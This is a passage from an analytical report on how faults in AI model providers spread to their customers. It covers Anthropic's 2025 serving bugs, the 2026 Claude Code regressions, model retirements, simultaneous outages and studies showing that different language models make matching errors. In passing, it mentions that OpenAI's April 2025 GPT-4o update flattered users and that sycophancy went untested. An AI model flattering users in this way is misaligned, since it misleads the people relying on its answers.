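Reports conflict on whether API customers received the new version. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on the day of the release that it was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. The Decoder reported a day later that the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, which would mean that developers could use it. OpenAI's release notes support Neowin's account. The March entry states that that month's version was in both ChatGPT and the API, while the 25 April entry does not mention the API. The Decoder may have been describing how the alias normally worked, without checking whether OpenAI had moved it yet.

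The update did not affect vendors that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o, because the most recent one, from November 2024, predated it. The update would have reached a hospital or bank mainly through employees who used ChatGPT itself.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A few months later, customers who had pinned their version of Claude got worse answers anyway. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and tries to provide the same quality on all of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults, all in the system that serves these models and none in the weights.

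The earliest was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread work among servers made this far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

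Customers' exposure depended heavily on where they bought the model. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's service. A hospital whose vendor bought Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic might have been affected, while one whose vendor bought it through Google almost certainly would not have been.

On 25 August, a mistake in the settings of some Google chips began to corrupt the model's output. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some computer code had obvious errors.

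The third fault was in how the serving system picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system chooses from the most probable. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these. It was supposed to risk mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but under certain conditions it dropped the most probable one. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for occasional dropped tokens. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper defect. The missing input in CrowdStrike's software had also caused no failure for months, until an ordinary change triggered one.

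Anthropic took weeks to understand what was happening. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Each fault had different symptoms on different machines, and one could spoil an answer but not reappear when someone sent the same request again.

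Anthropic reversed the corrupted settings on 2 September. On 4 September, a month after the routing fault began, it corrected the routing and restored the older way of picking tokens for one model. It restored the older method for another model on 12 September, and the routing correction was due to reach all platforms by 18 September. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, and the company credits detailed reports from users with helping it find the bugs.

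In its worst hour, the fault misrouted 16% of requests. The share of bad answers was probably lower, because a misrouted request could still have produced a good answer. The published figures don't include the number of wrong answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code, a product built around an AI model, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Its work got worse in spring 2026 because of problems in the product rather than the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the decline to three separate changes.

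On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. The company notified users in the program and let them reverse the change, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after complaints.

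On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. A bug made it delete all but the latest piece at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without most of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, automated tests and trials by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that engineers checked. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

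On 16 April, Anthropic added a sentence to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop linked to the new sentence. The company removed the sentence on 20 April.

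The changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random. LeadDev reports that one user, Laurenzo, reviewed 6,852 saved sessions and concluded that Claude had begun editing files before reading enough of them. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual ones. InfoQ quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling anyone, after publishing test results obtained with the old one. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had documented the causes in full. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic gave the full explanation only after the last fix.

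According to Anthropic, the changes did not affect the API or the system that runs the models, so vendors that sent their own requests to Claude were unaffected. But the changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents, so some of the changes may have reached people who had never used Claude Code. Pinning the model would not have helped, though staying on an older version of Claude Code might have avoided the deletion bug.

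### The three cases compared

Anthropic gives few exact dates of diagnosis. Where it gives none, the table uses the date of the fix, so the real time to diagnosis may have been shorter.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer changed | Weights | Serving system | Default setting, program code and system prompt |
| Who received it | ChatGPT users; API customers uncertain | Users of Anthropic's apps and API, and a few through Amazon and Google | Users of Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK |
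| How it was noticed | Complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | Complaints | Complaints |
| Time to diagnosis | About 3 days to recognise the problem; explanation published after 8 | Up to 30 days for routing, 8 for corrupted output, about 10 for token choice | Over a week for the deletion bug; up to 34 days for the default and 4 for the prompt |
| Time to reversal | 24 hours once begun, 5 days after the release started | 30 days for routing, 8 for corrupted output, 10 to 18 for token choice | 34 days for the default, 15 for the deletion bug, 4 for the prompt |

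OpenAI recognised its problem fastest. All ChatGPT users got the new version at about the same time, and its flattery was easy to spot and share. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests and lasted six times as long. Three incidents are too few to establish a rule, but a fault is plausibly harder to find when it affects a small and shifting share of requests.

In most of these cases, the company reversed the change quickly once it knew what to reverse. No technician had to visit a customer's office, because the model and most of the surrounding software run on the provider's or the reseller's computers. But restoring a good model does not correct the letters, code and summaries that people have already produced with a bad one.

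Users did much of the detecting in all three cases, but automated monitoring can also catch faults. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in answers that set off its content checks. The fault happened to affect something the company was already counting. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered the longest thinking time for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and did not restore it until 4 February, 25 days later.

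All three accounts come from the companies that made the mistakes. They are unusually detailed, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a figure as embarrassing as 16%. But a provider can report only the faults it found. A bug that affected one request in 10,000 and disappeared with the next software release might have gone unreported.

### When a provider retires the pinned version

Pinning a model version works only while the provider keeps that version running. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after announcing the retirement. Any program that still requests that model from Anthropic's API now gets an error. Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027, with 60 days' notice. The company says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones.

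Retiring a model causes a common-cause failure among vendors that missed the notice, because their products that rely on it all fail on the same published date. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers, who use Make to link programs into automated workflows, that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that day. A customer could have set up such a workflow a year earlier and forgotten that it contained a model. Anthropic emails customers who use its API directly, but tells those who use its models through cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A hospital using a vendor's product built on such a platform would learn of the retirement only if the vendor chose to pass on the warning.

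OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a model in general use, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, which is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI's list of shutdowns gives no reason for the shorter notice. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down at the same time as their base models.

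Retiring a model with advance notice is much less dangerous than sending out a file without warning, but it still forces an update on everyone who pinned the old version to avoid one. OpenAI recommends the same replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both, all of which shut down on the same day. If the vendors that now rely on these four models all took that advice, a fault in GPT-6 Luna would reach all of them.

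A provider can also withdraw a model with no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests, and later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. GPT-4o stayed available through the API both times, so vendors' products could keep using it, while employees who used ChatGPT directly had to change models.

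### A hypothetical update that leaves out warnings

The following example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented except where it borrows the length of a real incident.

Suppose 300 vendors sell programs that use the same model to summarise documents. Each vendor's product has 2,000 users, who each read five summaries per working day. For simplicity, assume every document contains one warning, such as a patient's allergy in a referral letter or a penalty for early repayment in a loan agreement. The model has always included these warnings. After an update, it omits them from 2% of summaries, at random, but is otherwise slightly better.

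A user would receive an incomplete summary about once every ten working days. The user might not notice, because the summary would still read well and they could find the omission only by checking the original document. If users compare one summary in 50 with the original, a typical user would catch an omission about once every 500 working days, or two years.

| Per working day | Summaries | Missing warnings | Omissions caught |
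|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 5 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| One vendor, 2,000 users | 10,000 | 200 | 4 |
| All 300 vendors | 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 1,200 |

Most people who caught an omission would probably correct it and move on, since people expect AI models to make mistakes. If one in 20 told the vendor, each vendor would get about one report a week.

A careful vendor might test the update before using it. If it tried the new version on 50 documents, the chance that every summary would include its warning is

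$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

More than a third of the vendors that ran this test would find nothing wrong. A vendor would need to test 149 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, and it might well dismiss a single omission as bad luck. It would also have to be looking for that kind of warning. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o covered many things but did not test for sycophancy.

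If the fault lasted as long as Anthropic's routing fault, from 5 August to 4 September, it would run for about 22 working days and remove 1.32 million warnings. Most of these omissions would do no harm, because the doctor already knew about the allergy or the customer never repaid the loan early. If one omission in 10,000 caused harm, 132 people would be affected, fewer than one for every two vendors. If the fault were reversed as quickly as OpenAI reversed its change in April 2025, about 240,000 warnings would be missing and, at the same rate, 24 people would be harmed.

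The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the vendors had pinned the earlier version, a fault in the new weights would do half the damage, but a fault in the serving system would still affect all of them. Some vendors' instructions to the model might also prevent some omissions. A vendor that told the model to list every allergy under its own heading would probably lose far fewer warnings than one that asked for a short summary.

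In this example, users across all the vendors would send about 60 reports a day about the same kind of missing warning, but the reports would go to 300 separate help desks. If they all went to one place, someone would probably see the pattern within a day or two.

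## Do different AI models fail independently?

A vendor that summarises referral letters could buy models from two companies and switch to the second whenever the first fails. That helps only if the two rarely fail together, which is doubtful for two reasons. Rival AI services may run on the same data centres and networks, so that one fault stops both. Rival models are also trained on much the same text using similar methods, so both may misread the same letter even when their services are running normally.

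*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes two dangers, as Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. "Concentration" means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. "Correlation" means that systems without a common provider fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. (Both lead to statistically correlated failures, so Zurich uses the word more narrowly than usual.) Correlation in Zurich's sense is harder to notice because nothing goes offline. Zurich expects that a pattern might emerge only through complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at separate companies.

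Between July and September 2026, the researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. They sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand each risk and how far its losses could spread. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often failures happen or what they cost, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the framework is conceptual and gives no probabilities of failure. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) says only that failures "could spread" across businesses and industries. The study is good evidence that insurers are worried, though nearly three-quarters of those interviewed work for a single insurer with a commercial interest in the subject. Evidence of how often different models fail together has to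 come from other sources.

### Three outages on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and Pulsetic's copies of the companies' status entries, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) for Claude and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) for OpenAI.

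| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, according to the company | 13:23 | 13:30 | between 14:43 and 14:58 |
| Progress | cause identified 13:41 | | mitigation in place 15:50 |
| End | 16:16 | about 17:07 | 16:55 |
| Company's explanation | "infrastructure issue" | outage at a Memphis data centre | "a routing error" |

All three had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a fault, and its cloud status history showed none for that day.

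The best candidate for a shared cause is a failure at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, which may have taken down both Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok, blamed the centre for its outage and apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had signed a deal earlier in the year to rent computing power from SpaceXAI. The two services failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic's list of affected models covered several generations, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, which suggests a fault in the machines that run the models rather than a change in any one model. This evidence is consistent with a failure in Memphis, but it would also fit a fault in Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier.

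The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later, and its spokesperson gave a different explanation. People who could not use Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make this a cascading failure, but a routing error can occur without extra traffic. CircleID reports that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Cloudflare's public status pages showed no major fault at the time. No common cause for all three outages has emerged, and their timing does not prove that there was one.

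How surprising a coincidence would it be? Suppose that each of three services has $\lambda$ outages a year at random times, each lasting a fraction $d$ of a year. If they fail independently, all three overlap about

$$3\lambda^3 d^2$$

times a year. With two three-hour outages a month each, that is about once in 200 years. With ten a month, it is about once in 20 months. The answer changes so much because it depends on the cube of the outage rate, and the rate depends on how small a fault counts as an outage. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but a triple outage unusual. Pulsetic lists Claude's incident that morning as major and OpenAI's as minor, so a fair calculation would have to count minor incidents too. Outages probably also bunch on American weekday mornings, when traffic climbs and engineers start making changes, and this makes overlaps more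 likely without any shared equipment.

Customers with two suppliers could lose both, whatever the cause. Duke University's IT office recorded faults in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services that day (Duke OIT's *AI*, 2026). Staff there who switched from one to the other during the overlap would have found both unreliable. Claude's outage also spread to at least one product built on it, since the company behind the programming tool Cursor attributed the tool's errors to "an upstream Anthropic issue", according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026).

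An incident six weeks earlier provides firmer evidence of trouble in the infrastructure beneath an AI service. OpenAI (2026) traced the 23 July errors in ChatGPT, its API and Codex to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted it again. The incident lasted almost seven hours in all. Any rival that depended on the same network in that region would have been exposed to the same fault. Similarly, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted several AI services together in November 2025.

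### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers were asking whether separately built systems fail separately long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make aircraft and reactor software safer by having several teams separately write the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. A mistake by one team would then do no harm unless another team made it too. They assumed that the teams' mistakes would be independent.

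John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

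The programs were reliable. They failed on an average of about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 130 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programmers can make the same mistake without copying one another. For example, several who had never spoken to one another took the natural shortcut of comparing the cosines of two angles, where the specification asked them to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with the program's limited precision, comparing cosines sometimes gave the wrong answer.

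Voting still cut the failure rate almost 20-fold. Knight and Leveson calculated how often a majority of three versions would be wrong, averaged over every possible group of three. The rate was about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been only about one in a million.

The experiment showed that separate authorship doesn't guarantee independent failures. That result holds even if, as critics objected, students are not professional engineers and a more careful development process might have removed the common mistakes.

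### Why separate work is not enough

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one version fails is $E[\theta]$. Two versions built separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta^2$, so the average chance that both fail is

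$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent, even if their authors shared nothing but the task.

Suppose that 1% of referral letters are hard, perhaps because they are bad scans of handwriting, and that any model misreads a hard letter half the time. On the other 99%, a model fails 0.5% of the time. Then

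$$E[\theta] = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00995,$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.00252.$$

Each model fails on about 1% of letters. If failures were independent, two models would both fail on about one letter in 10,000. They actually both fail on about one in 400, which is 25 times as often. Almost all of these joint failures are on the hard letters.

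Adding a third AI model helps less than one might expect. All three fail on about one letter in 800, where independence predicts one in a million. The beta-factor model, which describes equipment with a common cause of failure, similarly shows that extra backups help less than expected. But here the AI models fail together because the same letters are difficult for all three, not because an event has disabled them.

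Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to versions built by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard:

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If model A struggles with 1% of letters because of the handwriting and model B struggles with a different 1% because of tables of test results, both fail on about one letter in 13,400, slightly less often than if their failures were independent. A buyer looking for a second model should therefore consider where it fails as well as how often, and can infer little about where it fails from the fact that a different company makes it.

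### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question so far. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

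When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice would produce a match one time in three. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

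Random choice is a weak baseline, though. People who write multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, and two quite different models might both choose it, as two students might. Answer keys for large question sets also contain some mistakes. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same error. This could partly explain another result, that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched.

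That result is the most troubling for buyers, because they mostly choose between accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the supplier matters more. Coming from the same company adds about seven points and sharing an underlying architecture adds about eight, while higher accuracy in both models adds about five. Kim and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

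Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer, look like the same product under two names. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both for safety would have had almost no protection against errors on questions like these.

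Kim and colleagues' figures measure how often two models' answers match when both are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's formula instead concerns how often two models fail on the same input. The rate of matching wrong answers matters when someone uses one model to check another. For example, if a bank puts each question to two models and sends it to an employee when they disagree, a mistake gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer.

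Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If errors were independent and wrong answers random, both models would give the same wrong answer on about one question in 300, and the bank would accept it. If both models are instead wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the bank would accept a wrong answer on 2.4% of questions, or about one in 42. That is about seven times the rate with independent errors, but about a quarter of the rate if the bank relied on one model.

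Companies also use models to grade other models' work, and shared errors make those grades less reliable. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several providers as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The inflation was often greater for models from the judge's own company. A vendor that tests a new model this way could miss the faults that the model shares with its judge, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared the wrong assumption about 21 inputs.

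Today's models are much better than those of early 2025 and make fewer errors. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, the remaining errors may match more often. For example, if two models once both failed on 20% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they shared a wrong answer on 12% of all questions. If they now both fail on 4% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share one on 3.2%. The harm from shared errors could fall even as the models become more alike, at least until people trust them with more work.

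### When agreement is not error

*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) measured how closely eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China agreed about share prices, though models that agree may all be right. Each model received an earlier price and four economic indicators, such as inflation and unemployment, and had to predict the price on a later date. The tasks covered nine companies' shares and two index funds, with horizons from a day to a year. Each model completed 55 tasks, for a total of 440.

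The median correlation was positive for every pair of models. Correlations were strongest for predictions one day ahead, where every median was above 0.82. Claude and Mistral were the least correlated pair overall, with a mean correlation of 0.27. Choosing models from different countries did not eliminate the correlations.

McClellan did not measure accuracy, so the study shows that the models agreed, but not that they made the same errors. If a share price did rise, eight models that had predicted a rise were all right. Some of the agreement also came from the task, because every model saw the same earlier price. The formula in the paper correlates the values of the predictions, and if those values were prices, two models that repeated yesterday's price would look almost perfectly correlated. One pair of models had a mean correlation of 0.27, which is too low to support McClellan's conclusion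 that if one model predicts a rise, in general all of them will.

In a market, however, agreement between models can itself do harm. If many funds act on the same prediction and sell at once, their selling lowers the price, whether or not the prediction was reasonable. When two hospitals' models read a letter the same way, the agreement matters only if the reading is wrong.

### Algorithmic monoculture

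Hiring is another case in which decisions affect one another, because two firms can't both hire the same person. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), analyses hiring under monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Its result is a theorem about a simplified market, not a finding from data.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that choose from the same applicants, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with an algorithm available to both or by its own independent judgement, which is less accurate. They showed that under some conditions the algorithm is each firm's best choice, yet when both use it, even without a malfunction, they hire worse applicants on average than if both had used their own judgement.

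The following values, for the quality of a firm's hire, are made up to show how it can work.

| Method used by the firm and its rival | If the firm picks first | If it picks second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Firm uses judgement, rival the algorithm | 9 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| Firm uses the algorithm, rival judgement | 10 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Both use judgement | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

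A firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each firm's hires average 8, compared with 8.1 if both had used their own judgement. The firm that picks second suffers most, because it has to take the second applicant in the shared ranking. Using its own judgement, it could have spotted a strong applicant whom the first firm had overlooked.

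This requires competition for something scarce, so it does not apply to summaries or loan files. Even in hiring, the effect on applicants is disputed. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg (2024), who argue that monoculture can leave applicants better off on average, because the successful ones get several offers and can choose among them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. In one test, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none.

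Using a variety of models therefore gave interviews to most of the applicants whom a single model would have left with none. It still left far more of them without an interview than random rankings did, but some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case 20 excellent judges working separately would also have rejected them. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of CV and job themselves, and found that the models' departures from these human scores were strongly correlated. But if the human score for a CV was too low, every model would appear to have rated it too high, so some of that correlation may come from errors in the human scores.

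### What a second supplier buys

A second supplier helps most when the first has an outage or releases a bad update. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did not change Claude, and Anthropic's misrouted requests did not affect GPT-4o. In either case, a vendor that had already tested its instructions on both companies' models could have switched its customers to the other model. The overlap on 3 September is a reason to check that the second company doesn't rent from the same data centre, but even that day, a vendor with both suppliers would have had at least one working for most of the time Claude was down before 14:43.

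The difficulty with a bad update is knowing when to switch. In the earlier example, a vendor produces 10,000 summaries a day, and a faulty update strips the warning from 2% of them. Users would report about one omission a week. If the vendor also ran 200 of each day's letters through a second company's model and compared the summaries, about four of the first model's would lack the warning. Even if the second model left out the same warning in half of those cases, the comparison would show about two clear discrepancies a day. Someone would have to pick them out from many harmless differences in wording, but the vendor would still learn of the fault much sooner than it would from one complaint a week.

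Comparing two models' answers cannot reveal an error that both make. Such errors have probably been present since the models' release, but a change in the world could trigger many of them at once. For example, if a health service introduced a referral form that listed allergies in an unusual place, models from several companies might all start missing them on the same morning, even if no company had updated its model.

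A vendor can measure this weakness before it signs a second contract. It could give both models the same 1,000 letters and have people check the results. If each model fails on 20 letters and the failures are independent, both should fail on the same letter less than once on average. If both fail on ten of the same letters, the second model would catch only half of the first one's mistakes, and a less accurate model that fails on different letters might be the better choice.

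## How far does the outage serve as a precedent for AI?

The file that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 contained no AI model, so the outage can be a precedent for AI only by analogy. The analogy depends on six things that were true of Falcon:

1. Many critical services relied on it.
2. CrowdStrike could change it remotely.
3. A serious defect passed CrowdStrike's tests.
4. The change reached customers before they could check it.
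5. Nobody was responsible for the total harm that a failure could do.
6. Customers could not quickly recover from its failure or carry on without what it had disabled.

If all six conditions are true of an AI model, one mistake by its provider could disrupt critical services in many places at once. Remote control, inadequate tests and instant delivery make a widespread fault possible. The harm depends on how much critical work relies on the model and how soon people can manage without it.

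### How much critical work depends on one model?

Three providers' models account for over 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. This figure doesn't show how many critical services a single fault would reach, because a deployment may do anything from drafting advertisements to approving insurance claims, and two customers of the same provider may use different models.

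Asset managers use AI mainly to support decisions that people make, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. Canadian institutions had mostly kept to lower-risk uses, such as making internal processes more efficient, according to the *FIFAI II* workshop report from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which co-hosted the workshop on AI and financial stability in October 2025.

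Some financial AI acts automatically. A bank's fraud detector, for example, can block a payment before anyone has looked at it. In the spring 2023 survey that Cecchetti and colleagues reproduce, banks mostly used older statistical methods and few used language models, though they have probably adopted many more since then. But a fraud detector that one bank has built from its own data is not a shared dependency, however important it is to that bank.

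The harm from a model's mistake depends heavily on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a letter can still open the letter. If a hospital let an AI agent cancel and rebook appointments, nobody would be there to catch a mistake before it affected the patient.

The doctor's check may be weaker than it sounds. Cecchetti and colleagues cite Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), who found that people relied too heavily on advice they knew came from an AI. They followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and was against their own interests.

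AI is more like the Falcon case when agents act automatically. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the example of a fleet of software agents that share one model and can edit, approve and release code. A bad model update would worsen every agent's judgement at once, so having many agents would not spread the risk. The example is theoretical, and its parameters are illustrative.

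Businesses seem wary of going this far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents, which is worrying if the rest have already given agents important work.

A company can also misjudge which of its tools are important. *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors* reports that bank risk teams had not generally rated CrowdStrike as a critical supplier before July 2024. The head of information security at a large global bank said that banks "see them as utilities and never think of them going down". An AI tool that drafts replies to customers might seem just as unimportant until the bank no longer has enough staff to write them itself.

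*Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning from the ESRB, notes that a bank may find it hard to establish everywhere it uses AI, because AI is in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and links with other companies. On this evidence, reliance on shared models for critical work is real but still mostly indirect, with a person making the final decision. This dependence is weaker than that of Falcon's customers, but it would become much stronger if agents took over those decisions.

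### Control, testing and delivery

AI providers have even more control over their products than CrowdStrike had over Falcon. CrowdStrike had to get its file onto each computer, so machines that were switched off were unaffected. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a reseller's computers, so a change can affect a customer's next request. Models that customers download and run themselves are an exception. Cecchetti and colleagues note that these could reduce dependence on a few companies, but could also escape oversight.

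Defects in AI products also get through testing, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic's faults in serving Claude showed. These defects are harder to find than CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike could have found its defect by loading the file on one Windows computer, because a crash is unmistakable. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and often there is no single correct answer to compare them with, so a tester has to measure how often the model goes wrong.

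Suppose an update raises the share of summaries that omit a warning from 2% to 2.5%. A tester who compares a separate sample from each version, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, needs a sample size of about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.025\times0.975)}{0.005^2} \approx 13{,}800.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Someone would have to check about 13,800 summaries from each version against the original letters. That check would cover only missing warnings, and the update might also have made the model worse at reading dosages.

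An AI model's customers have more chance to check a change than Falcon's customers had to check a content update, because users of a model can pin the old version while they test the new one. But pinning does not hold back changes to the system that serves the model.

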